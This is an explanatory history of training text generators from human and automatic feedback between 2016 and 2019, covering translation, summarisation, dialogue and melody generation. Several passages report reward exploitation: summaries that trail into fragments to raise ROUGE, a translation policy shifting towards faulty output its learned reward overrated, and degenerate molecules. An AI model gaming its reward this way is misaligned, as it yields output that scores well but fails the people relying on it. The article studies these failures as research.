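# Learning from human feedback in language processing before large language models, 2016 to 2019

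## What did it mean to train a text generator from feedback in 2016?

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. A judgement may be a star rating, a choice between two candidates, or a reaction from someone who wasn't trying to rate anything. In language processing, the model is usually a text generator, such as a translation system, a summariser or a chatbot. Between 2016 and 2019, a few research groups worked out how to train such systems this way. At first they mostly used computed scores instead of human judgements, but by 2019 researchers at OpenAI were fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on people's choices between texts. Much of the method came from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that gives a program's actions numerical scores and trains the program to take high-scoring actions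 more often.

### Next-word training and its problems

In 2016 the usual translation or dialogue model was a recurrent neural network. Such a network processes text one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarises the words so far. From this summary it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network so that the next word of a human-written example becomes more probable. For an example text w₁, …, w_T, the quantity to minimise is

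L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

During training, the network always receives the correct preceding words as input, a practice called teacher forcing. When it translates a new sentence, it has to continue from its own output instead. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called this mismatch "exposure bias". Because the network hasn't trained on sentences containing its own mistakes, one wrong word can easily lead to more.

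Researchers also objected more broadly that predicting the next word of an example is a different goal from producing a good text. The difference was obvious in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) pointed out that dialogue models tended to produce "I don't know" whatever the input. Generic replies are sound predictions because they are frequent in the training data and fit almost any context, but they also close the conversation down. When the researchers had two copies of a baseline model talk to each other, the copies got stuck repeating "See you later".

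Translation researchers judged their systems by BLEU, an automatic score that runs here from 0 to 100. BLEU measures the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference translation. It combines these shares in a geometric mean and penalises output that is too short. Next-word training does not optimise BLEU, and ordinary gradient methods cannot, because the score jumps as words change and so has no usable derivative.

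The other problem was the effort of producing reference translations. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) noted that writing or correcting them takes professional expertise, whereas lay users could supply weaker feedback, perhaps just through how they interact with a translated web page. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) similarly noted that bilingual speakers can rate a translation much faster than they can write one.

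### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning was attractive here because it needs only a score for a finished output. The text generator is called a *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far. The product of these probabilities over the words in an output y is p(y|x), the probability of producing y for input x. The *reward* R is a number that measures how good y is, and it can come from a formula, a person, or another network. Training aims to raise the average reward of outputs sampled from the policy.

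The standard tool is the *policy gradient*. The training program samples an output y, obtains its reward, and moves the network's parameters in the direction

(R − b) ∇ log p(y|x)

The term ∇ log p(y|x) is the direction that makes y more probable. The baseline b is a typical reward, such as a running average. The update makes an output more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. The formula doesn't differentiate the reward R, so BLEU and a person's rating work equally well as R.

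A policy with two candidate outputs might give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The network computes these probabilities from two raw scores, called logits. If the program samples B, the reward is 0.8 and the baseline is 0.5, then R − b = 0.3. The gradient of log p(B) is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for B's logit and −0.6 for A's. Multiplying by 0.3 gives +0.18 for B and −0.18 for A. With a step size of 1, B's probability rises from 0.40 to about 0.49. If the reward had been 0.2, the signs would have flipped and B's probability would have dropped to about 0.32.

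Without a baseline, the poor reward of 0.2 would still have made B slightly more likely, because it is positive. Subtracting b leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and reduces its noise. In translation experiments, Kreutzer and colleagues gained around 1 BLEU point from an average-reward baseline alone.

The method has a serious weakness in language. There are so many possible outputs that a policy that starts out random almost never samples a sentence good enough to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain policy-gradient training to converge from a random start within a reasonable time, so they trained the network on example texts first and only then brought in the reward. The network at the end of that first stage is the *starting model*, and the neural translation and dialogue studies of these years all had one.

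### Rewards from formulas

The earliest of these systems took their rewards from automatic metrics. Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook, kept next-word training for the beginning of each sentence and applied the policy gradient to the last two or three words, then gradually extended the rewarded part until it covered the whole sentence. On German–English translation, BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73. On headline writing they rewarded ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output, and it rose from 13.01 to 16.22. But the improvement was fairly specific to the metric. The headline model rewarded for ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of plain next-word training.

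A single score per sentence also gives little indication of which words raised or lowered it. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) added a second network, the critic, which estimates the finished translation's expected score for every possible next word. The critic takes the reference translation as an input, which makes the estimate much easier. On the same German–English data, the method gained 2.3 BLEU points over next-word training when the system output the most probable word at each step, but only about 1 point with beam search, a slower procedure that tracks several partial translations at once. Both methods addressed the mismatch between training and scoring, but they did not reduce cost, because every reward required a reference translation.

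Dialogue has no single correct reply to compare against, so Li and colleagues wrote a reward by hand. A quarter of the weight went to ease of answering, which was high when a next-word model was unlikely to follow the turn with one of eight dull phrases. Another quarter penalised repeating the content of the speaker's previous turn. The remaining half rewarded coherence, measured by how well the reply and the preceding turns predicted each other. Two copies of the model then conversed for up to five turns, and a policy gradient trained the model to increase the combined reward.

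Human judges compared the new model with a strong baseline that already discouraged generic replies. The two did not differ significantly on single replies (40% wins, 36% losses for the new model), but on whole simulated conversations the new model won 72% of the time and lost 12%. The reward penalised repetition only between a speaker's consecutive turns, so some dialogues repeated in longer cycles, with the two copies asking each other's name and age again and again. Li and colleagues conceded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and said that ideally the rewards would come from people.

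The clearest warning came from summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one news summariser on next-word prediction, one on a ROUGE reward, and one on a weighted mix of the two. They then had people score 100 summaries from each system from 1 to 10, with five raters per summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
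|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mix of both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system with the best ROUGE score was by far the least readable. Its summaries often trailed off into short fragments. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, a summary ending in stray words and full stops scored 50.00, while the far more readable summary from the system trained on next-word prediction scored 41.58. This was possible because ROUGE counts overlapping words and does not measure grammar. Raising the measured reward in ways that do not improve what it was meant to measure is called *reward exploitation*.

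The mixed objective helped because next-word training kept pulling the system back towards ordinary prose. KL control does this another way, by penalizing the policy p for moving away from the starting model q. It measures the distance with the *KL divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are equal. In the two-output example above, the step that raised the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.49 produced a divergence of about 0.016.

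### Bandit feedback

A text generator trained without reference outputs has much less information to learn from. It produces one output and receives a score for it, but doesn't find out what a correct output would have been or how any alternative would have scored. This is called *bandit feedback*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler who pulls one arm finds out what that machine pays and nothing about the others. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word translations, and the system can test only one of them.

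Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), a group around Heidelberg University, showed that learning was still possible in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*. They took an older, non-neural kind of translation system built on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to news commentary by re-ranking its candidate translations. BLEU rose from 25.79 to 27.05, compared with 28.54 for a system with full access to news references. They had in mind a user who personalises a translation system by scoring its output, but they simulated this feedback with a program that compared each translation with a hidden reference and passed on only the resulting score.

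Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, tried pairwise preferences as well as numerical scores. The learner receives only the information about which of two outputs is better, a judgement they expected people to find easier than scoring. This method converged fastest of those they compared, on both translation and a simpler grammatical task. The preferences were again derived from reference outputs hidden from the learner.

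Kreutzer and colleagues then applied the approach to neural networks, again starting with a system trained on parliamentary proceedings but now translating from French into English. The reward was a score similar to BLEU. The best gains were 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary, from 27.20 to 31.28, and 5.89 on TED talks. Further training on news references took the same starting news model to 33.31, so scores for single translations recovered about two thirds of the benefit of having references. They also reduced performance on the original parliamentary text less than training on references did. Pairwise preferences did less well this time, gaining at most 1.79 points on news and nothing significant on the talks.

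These results are evidence about how well the algorithms learn from simulated feedback. A simulated score is consistent and always available, and it measures the same thing as the evaluation. Human ratings are not guaranteed to have any of these properties, and translation experiments using them came later.

### Reward models

People are also slow, and a policy may need rewards for hundreds of thousands of sampled outputs, far more than anyone will judge. A *reward model* is a network trained on the outputs that people have judged to predict the rewards for the rest.

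How to train it depends on what people were asked. If they gave ratings, the usual loss is the squared error, (r̂(y) − h)², where r̂(y) is the predicted reward and h the human rating. A prediction of 3.2 for an output with a rating of 4 costs 0.64. If they made comparisons there is no target number to aim at, and the Bradley–Terry formula fills the gap by turning two predicted rewards into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

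P(A ≻ B) = exp r̂(A) / (exp r̂(A) + exp r̂(B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model predicts rewards of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a model trained on comparisons has no natural zero point, and researchers usually rescale its output before using it.

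*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that this could work with real people and fairly little of their time. The tasks involved simulated robots and Atari games, not language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained on its predictions. With 700 human comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In one game the system never got past the first level, and in another it beat a standard algorithm that had the true score. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which have no obvious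 reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

They preferred comparisons to scores because people's comparisons were more consistent. To test whether the choice also affected learning, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward and trained the reward model on either its comparisons or its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the scale of rewards varied a lot. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

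The timing of feedback also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy later reached situations those comparisons didn't cover, and the predicted reward stopped matching the real one. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. To address this, they kept asking people for new comparisons throughout training.

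## Could translation systems learn from people's ratings?

The bandit experiments of 2016 and 2017 gave translation systems clean, consistent scores, but human raters use coarse scales, disagree with one another, and can be strict or generous with everything they rate. Before researchers trained neural translation systems on real ratings, Nguyen and colleagues tested how far a learning algorithm could tolerate these flaws. They simulated human ratings during training by computing scores from reference translations and then distorting them.

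### Simulated raters

Nguyen and colleagues used an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that reads the source sentence and the words translated so far, then estimates the score V that the finished translation will receive. After sampling a translation and obtaining its score R, the training program moves the policy's parameters, for each word yₜ, in the direction

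(R − Vₜ) ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the policy gradient with a baseline that depends on the sentence and the position within it. The researchers first tried the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues but could not get reasonable results, partly because it relies on reference translations, which a system that learns from ratings does not have.

The undistorted score was sentence-BLEU, which is BLEU computed for a single sentence. The first distortion rounded this score, since people usually rate on a scale with a few steps. The second added random noise. To decide how much noise to add, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 sentences that several crowd workers had rated, and found that raters disagreed most about middling translations. On a 100-point scale, their formula for the noise's standard deviation is 0.64s − 0.02 for a true score s below 50, and 67 − 0.67s for a score of 50 or more.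 The third distortion raised the score to a power ρ, which imitates a harsh rater if ρ is above 1 and a generous one if it is below 1.

| Distortion | Calculation | Result for a true score of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, g = 5 | round(5 × 0.34) / 5 | 40 |
| Rater noise | standard deviation 0.64 × 34 − 0.02 ≈ 22 | between 12 and 56 about two thirds of the time |
| Harsh rater, ρ = 4 | 0.34⁴ | about 1 |

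The systems translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English and received one score for each of roughly 165,000 sentences. With undistorted scores, per-sentence BLEU, averaged over the translations sampled during training, rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. Rounding the scores did no harm if the scale had at least six steps, and most degrees of harshness or generosity reduced the gain by less than a tenth. Noise did the most damage, and at the level measured in human raters it reduced the gains by about 30%.

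These results are encouraging, but the simulated raters' random errors centred on the true score, so they averaged out over many sentences. Even the harshest simulated rater still ranked a better translation above a worse one, whereas real raters might systematically prefer the worse translation.

Over 95% of the sentences had already appeared, with reference translations, in the starting model's training data. On unseen talks, BLEU rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues also tried weak starting models that had made only one pass through their training data. Another pass with references raised these models' BLEU on unseen talks by 3.94 points for German and 2.31 for Chinese, while a pass with scores raised it by only 1.61 and 0.92.

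### Star ratings at eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used ratings from real customers. The shopping site eBay translated English product titles into Spanish, and visitors could hover over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. They trained their system offline, on a log of translations from an older system, because a company doesn't want to show its customers experimental translations from a system still in training.

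The starting model, which had not been trained on any product titles, scored 28.38 BLEU. After training on customers' star ratings, it scored 28.19. The researchers then repeated the training with the ratings shuffled among the translations, and the score was again 28.19, so the system had learned no more from the real ratings than from the shuffled ones.

The method itself could learn from better scores. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the star ratings with simulated scores, BLEU reached 30.19. It fell back to 28.20 when they shuffled those scores.

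So the problem lay in the ratings. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). The experts also hardly agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Titles such as "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP" are strings of keywords, and it isn't obvious what a good translation of them looks like. Customers gave the translation of that title one star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. Customers weren't told what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the photograph, the product or their purchase.

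A reward model trained on the star ratings made matters worse. It predicted unseen ratings with a correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the same kind of network trained on simulated scores. Training a policy with it raised the predicted reward and left BLEU almost unchanged at 28.41. But the policy's translation edit rate, roughly the percentage of words that must be changed to match a reference, rose from 57.6 to 64.3. The reward model had overrated translations with serious faults, and the policy had shifted towards producing them. This is reward exploitation with a reward learned from people.

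Kreutzer and colleagues had more success learning from customers' clicks. When a Spanish-speaking customer types a query, eBay translates it into English to search the catalogue, then translates the titles it finds into Spanish. A title the customer clicks on is probably relevant, and the query contains the customer's own words for the item. Someone searching for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) might get a title that calls the lock *cerradura*. The researchers used 164,065 such clicks to assign a reward to each word of a translation, 1 if it matched a word in the query and 0 if it didn't. They combined this with next-word training on the logged translations, because otherwise the system would have learned to output only query words.

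BLEU rose from 28.38 to 34.52. Query recall, the percentage of query words that turn up in the translated title, rose from 45.96 to 68.12. (The researchers describe this as 12 points, but their own figures differ by 22.)

Most of the improvement came from training on many product titles in Spanish and had little to do with the customers' queries. A system trained on the same logged translations without the query reward reached 34.39 BLEU and a recall of 63.21. The query reward added 0.13 BLEU points and about 5 points of recall, so it mainly improved the choice of particular words, which is also what it measured.

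### A smaller study with more careful raters

If unreliable ratings caused the trouble at eBay, collecting ratings under better conditions might help. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5. Another fourteen compared the same translations in pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether each student judged them the same way both times.

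The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. It was 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for comparisons, so neither task was clearly more reliable. However, researchers can correct ratings for a rater's habits, which they can't do for comparisons. They standardise each rating by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the spread of that person's ratings. A 4 from someone who averages 4.5 with a spread of 0.5 becomes −1, and a 4 from someone who averages 3 with a spread of 1 becomes +1. Standardising raised agreement on ratings to 0.282. The students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant.

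Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. They compared each model's scores with the translation edit rate on unseen sentences. A lower edit rate means a better translation, so a good reward model's scores should correlate strongly and negatively with it. The correlations were −0.219 for ratings and −0.131 for comparisons. Both are weak, though the first is not far from the −0.257 of a model trained on simulated scores for the same translations.

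| Training | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 |
| Ratings used directly, no reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model from comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model from ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model from simulated scores | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated scores | 32.5 |

A gain of 1.1 points from 800 translations is a good result in a field where training sets run to millions of sentences. The attempt at eBay failed with nearly a hundred times as many titles. Using the ratings to train a reward model also worked better than training the translation system on them directly, because the reward model could score new translations as the system produced them.

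The students had rated only 800 translations, too few for a neural network, which soon memorises them. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore also trained the reward models on 90,000 translations of other text with simulated scores. Four out of five training batches came from this simulated data.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler concluded that ratings were the more useful kind of feedback. A year later, OpenAI's researchers reached the opposite decision when they fine-tuned GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe an early version in which labellers rated texts from 1 to 10. They acknowledged that a rating can carry more information than a choice between texts, but abandoned the scale for practical reasons. Two good labellers would often use it differently, so the ratings needed normalising. Many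 ratings clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by following a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted as the policy changed during training, because labellers got used to the new texts and adjusted their standards.

Drift in labellers' standards is a serious problem for a reward model that pools ratings from different stages of training. If a text gets a 7 early on and an equally good one gets a 5 later, the model is trained on contradictory scores. Asking labellers to choose between texts from the same stage avoids this, because each labeller applies the same standard to all of them. The students in the translation study judged one fixed set of outputs, so their ratings couldn't have revealed this drift. Standardising each person's ratings once would not have removed it.

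The Heidelberg group returned to the dispute in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), by Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence. They objected to "blanket statements" in favour of comparisons and wrote that Ziegler and colleagues had not evaluated how reliable their feedback was. This is not quite fair, because Ziegler and colleagues reported how often two labellers picked the same text out of four (38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries, against 25% by chance), though they gave no matching figure for the ratings they had dropped. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence also cited agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, a much wider gap than the original 0.231 and 0.239. The higher figures cover only the most self-consistent students, eight of the sixteen who gave ratings and five of the fourteen who made comparisons.

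Newer evidence from translation suggests that the choice of judging method affects agreement between raters less than either side assumed. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same outputs in three ways, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement on which of two translations was better.

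| Task | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Mark the errors in two, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

The professionals agreed about as much as the students had seven years earlier. Choosing between two translations was barely more reliable than judging them separately, although Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors. Reliability improved most when raters saw two translations together and marked the errors in each.

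Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model people would prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical mistake in a single answer, while another slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, yet most people would rather have the first. Bradley–Terry training, which infers the strength of a preference from how often an answer wins, does not solve this, because a spelling correction and a life-saving correction can both win nearly every time.

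As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better of two responses. The labellers said this took 6–10% longer than just choosing. With 25,000 of these judgements, a model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity it had to predict, but the result indicates that the amounts contain information the choices lack. However, Whitfill and Slocum also reject ordinary five-point scales, such as star ratings, arguing that a 5 is not five times as good as a 1.

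Like OpenAI, the field has mostly preferred rankings to ratings in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on rankings as the common practice, with ratings often kept as additional information. Rankings are a reasonable default when the policy and the labellers keep changing. For a fixed set of outputs and a stable group of raters, the translation results give no reason to avoid ratings.

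### Did the reward cause the gains?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem raised a more damaging objection in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They trained a German–English system with a reward computed from BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

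They attributed this to what they call the peakiness effect. A trained translation system already puts most of its probability on a few words, so it mostly samples those. Without a baseline, a positive reward raises the probability of whatever word was sampled, which is usually one that was already likely. Over a very large number of samples these effects would cancel out, but in real training the system sees each context only a few times. The likely words therefore become even more likely, which can raise the system's BLEU score even if it has learned nothing about quality.

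Choshen and colleagues also doubted that the method could correct real mistakes. In simulations with realistic starting probabilities, the right word became the system's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. But when their actual translation system preferred a wrong word, the right one ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

The objection partly applies to Nguyen and colleagues. Their main measure was the average score of sampled translations, which can rise simply because a peakier policy samples fewer odd words. They also did not test a constant reward. However, their gains shrank as they made the scores noisier, so the reward must have contributed something.

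Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. When the starting model had already trained on the same kind of text, rewards added at most about 0.5 BLEU points. This setting was close to that of the Jerusalem experiments, where the system had little left to learn and a small side effect could account for the whole gain. When the starting model had trained on general text and had to adapt to TED talks, informative rewards raised BLEU from 20.35 to as much as 24.86 with the policy gradient, and to 27.08 with a related method that compares several translations of each sentence. A constant reward produced no notable gain in this setting, even though it made the policy peakier. Subtracting a baseline from the reward added almost 2 points.

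These rewards were again simulated from BLEU, so the reply supports the algorithm but gives no direct evidence about human raters. It does help interpret the study of students' ratings, because that study also adapted a German–English system from general text to TED talks. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that training on new sentences without an informative reward achieved almost nothing, so the 1.1-point gain in 2018 probably came from the reward model. It is harder to tell how much the 800 human-rated translations contributed to that reward model and how much the 90,000 simulated scores did, since Kreutzer and colleagues reported no run with the simulated scores alone.

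## How could a model pursue a reward and still write plausible text?

Paulus and colleagues combined the ROUGE reward with next-word training to keep the reward from ruining their summaries. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used a more general method. They kept a fixed copy of the starting model throughout reward training and penalised the policy for moving away from it. They took this penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory. They pointed out that reward training in earlier systems, such as those of Ranzato and colleagues and Li and colleagues, overwrote what the starting model had learned.

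### The penalty and its optimum

If p is the starting model and q the policy, KL control looks for the q that maximises

E[r]/c − KL(q‖p)

Here E[r] is the average reward of outputs sampled from q, and c is a positive number chosen by the researchers. A larger c gives the reward less weight and keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Later papers usually write the same objective as E[r] − β KL(q‖p), with β in place of c.

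The best possible q has a simple formula. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

Σ_y q(y) [r(y)/c + log p(y) − log q(y)]

Now let q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/c) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/c) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then r(y)/c + log p(y) equals log q\*(y) + log Z, and the objective becomes

log Z − KL(q‖q\*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = q\*. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/c) and then rescaled. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives essentially this proof.

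Suppose there are only three possible outputs. With c = 1, the multiplied probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.01. Dividing each by their sum, 3.25, gives the fourth row of this table.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| KL control, c = 3 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| KL control, c = 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
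| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula also shows how the penalty keeps text plausible. If one output is a million times less probable than another under the starting model, its reward has to be about 13.8c higher for the two to become equally probable. The gap for gibberish is usually much larger, so its reward is rarely high enough to compensate.

The penalty also discourages good but unusual text. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of planning tasks, concludes that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable, but can hold back learning when that model is weak and gives correct steps a low probability.

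### Why the penalty preserves variety

A policy that only maximises reward will produce a single output, or several if they tie for the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even with a perfect reward. A language model that produces only one sentence is undesirable, however good that sentence is.

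In the KL penalty, the term log p(y) favours outputs that are likely under the starting model, and the term −log q(y) favours a policy that spreads its probability over many outputs. Without the second term, the policy would settle on the output with the highest r/c + log p. In the example with c = 3, that is output A, so the policy would stay plausible but produce A every time.

The protection has limits, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Differences in reward have an exponential effect on probability, so with a weak penalty the optimum puts nearly all the probability on a single output. With c = 0.1, output C in the example would have over 99.999999% of the probability. The penalty also doesn't even out the probabilities of answers with equal rewards. If A and B had the same reward, A would remain three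 and a half times as likely as B at any value of c.

### From Q-learning to Ψ-learning

Jaques and colleagues trained their policies with Q-learning, a different method from the policy gradient. In Q-learning, a network estimates a value Q(s, a) for every possible next word a after the text so far, s. This value is the total reward to expect from writing a and then continuing as well as possible. Training moves the estimate towards the target

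r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the text with a added and the maximum is over all possible next words a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the target needs only a recorded word and its reward, Q-learning can in principle learn from text that some other model wrote.

The simplest way to bring in the starting model is to add log p(a|s) to the reward. In Magenta's *tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a blog post from Google's music-generation project, Jaques noted that this leaves out the part of the penalty that encourages variety. The researchers therefore adapted an existing method, Ψ-learning, whose target is

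r(s, a)/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

Here a log-sum-exp replaces the hard maximum. It includes every possible next word and gives the most weight to the best ones. The policy then chooses each word with probability proportional to exp Ψ(s, a).

If the three outputs in the example are single words that end the text, their Ψ values at c = 1 are −0.36, −0.61 and 0.70. The hard maximum of these values is 0.70, and their log-sum-exp is log 3.25 ≈ 1.18. Exponentiating and rescaling the values gives 0.22, 0.17 and 0.62, the optimum in the table.

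### Melodies and molecules

Jaques published the first version of this work in November 2016, after an internship at Google Brain, and the full version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2017. The starting model was a small recurrent network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, and it tended to repeat the same note many times. The researchers based a reward on rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint, such as staying in key and moving back after a large leap. The reward subtracted 100 points for each excessive repetition of a note and added 3 if the melody's highest note occurred only once.

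| Share of notes or melodies | Starting model | With Q-learning | With Ψ-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% |

The policies improved most where the reward was large, but the share of melodies with a unique highest note fell. The researchers also trained a policy on the rules alone, without the starting model. The starting model assigned that policy's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what it would assign to random choices among the 38 possible events. The average for the other policies was well above this.

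People took part only by judging the finished melodies. In 192 ratings, online workers heard two melodies and chose the one they preferred. They clearly preferred the reward-trained policies to the starting model, but had no significant preference between Q-learning and Ψ-learning. The comparison left out the policy trained on the rules alone, so it supports combining rules with examples over using examples alone, but doesn't test how much the penalty improved the melodies for listeners.

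The second task was to generate drug-like molecules, written as strings of letters and symbols. Creatine, for example, is CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N. Only 30.3% of the starting model's strings described a valid molecule, and reward training raised this to 35.8%. The reward also covered ease of synthesis and two measures related to usefulness as a drug. During development, the policy exploited the reward by producing the one-letter molecule N over and over, or long chains such as CCCCC, which scored unrealistically well on one of the drug measures. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for very short strings and long runs of carbon.

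KL control had not prevented chains of carbon, probably because carbon is very common in the training data and the starting model therefore gave them a fairly high probability. Even with the extra penalties, the final policy tended to generate simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Its average score on a general measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

*Sequence Tutor* belongs to this history because of its method, which Jaques applied to people's reactions in 2019 and Ziegler and colleagues used with GPT-2 the same year. *Sequence Tutor* itself did not generate sentences or translations, and its training used no human feedback.

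### Learning from a log of conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted a chatbot to learn from how people respond to it in ordinary conversation. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website, some trained on film dialogue and others on Reddit discussions. Over several months they collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply, then trained new policies offline on this fixed log.

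One reason for working offline was safety. A chatbot that learns online from the public can pick up bad behaviour before anyone has tested it, and the researchers cited a Microsoft chatbot that turned pro-Hitler within a day in 2016. Another reason, given in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that talking to a system early in training is tedious because most of its output is nonsense.

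The reward was a weighted sum of seven measurements with roughly equal weights:

- how positive the user's reply was, according to a network trained to predict the emojis in tweets
- whether the user's mood improved during the conversation
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha" in the user's reply
- how many words the user typed
- how long the conversation lasted
- how similar in meaning the chatbot's reply was to the user's message
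- whether the chatbot asked a question

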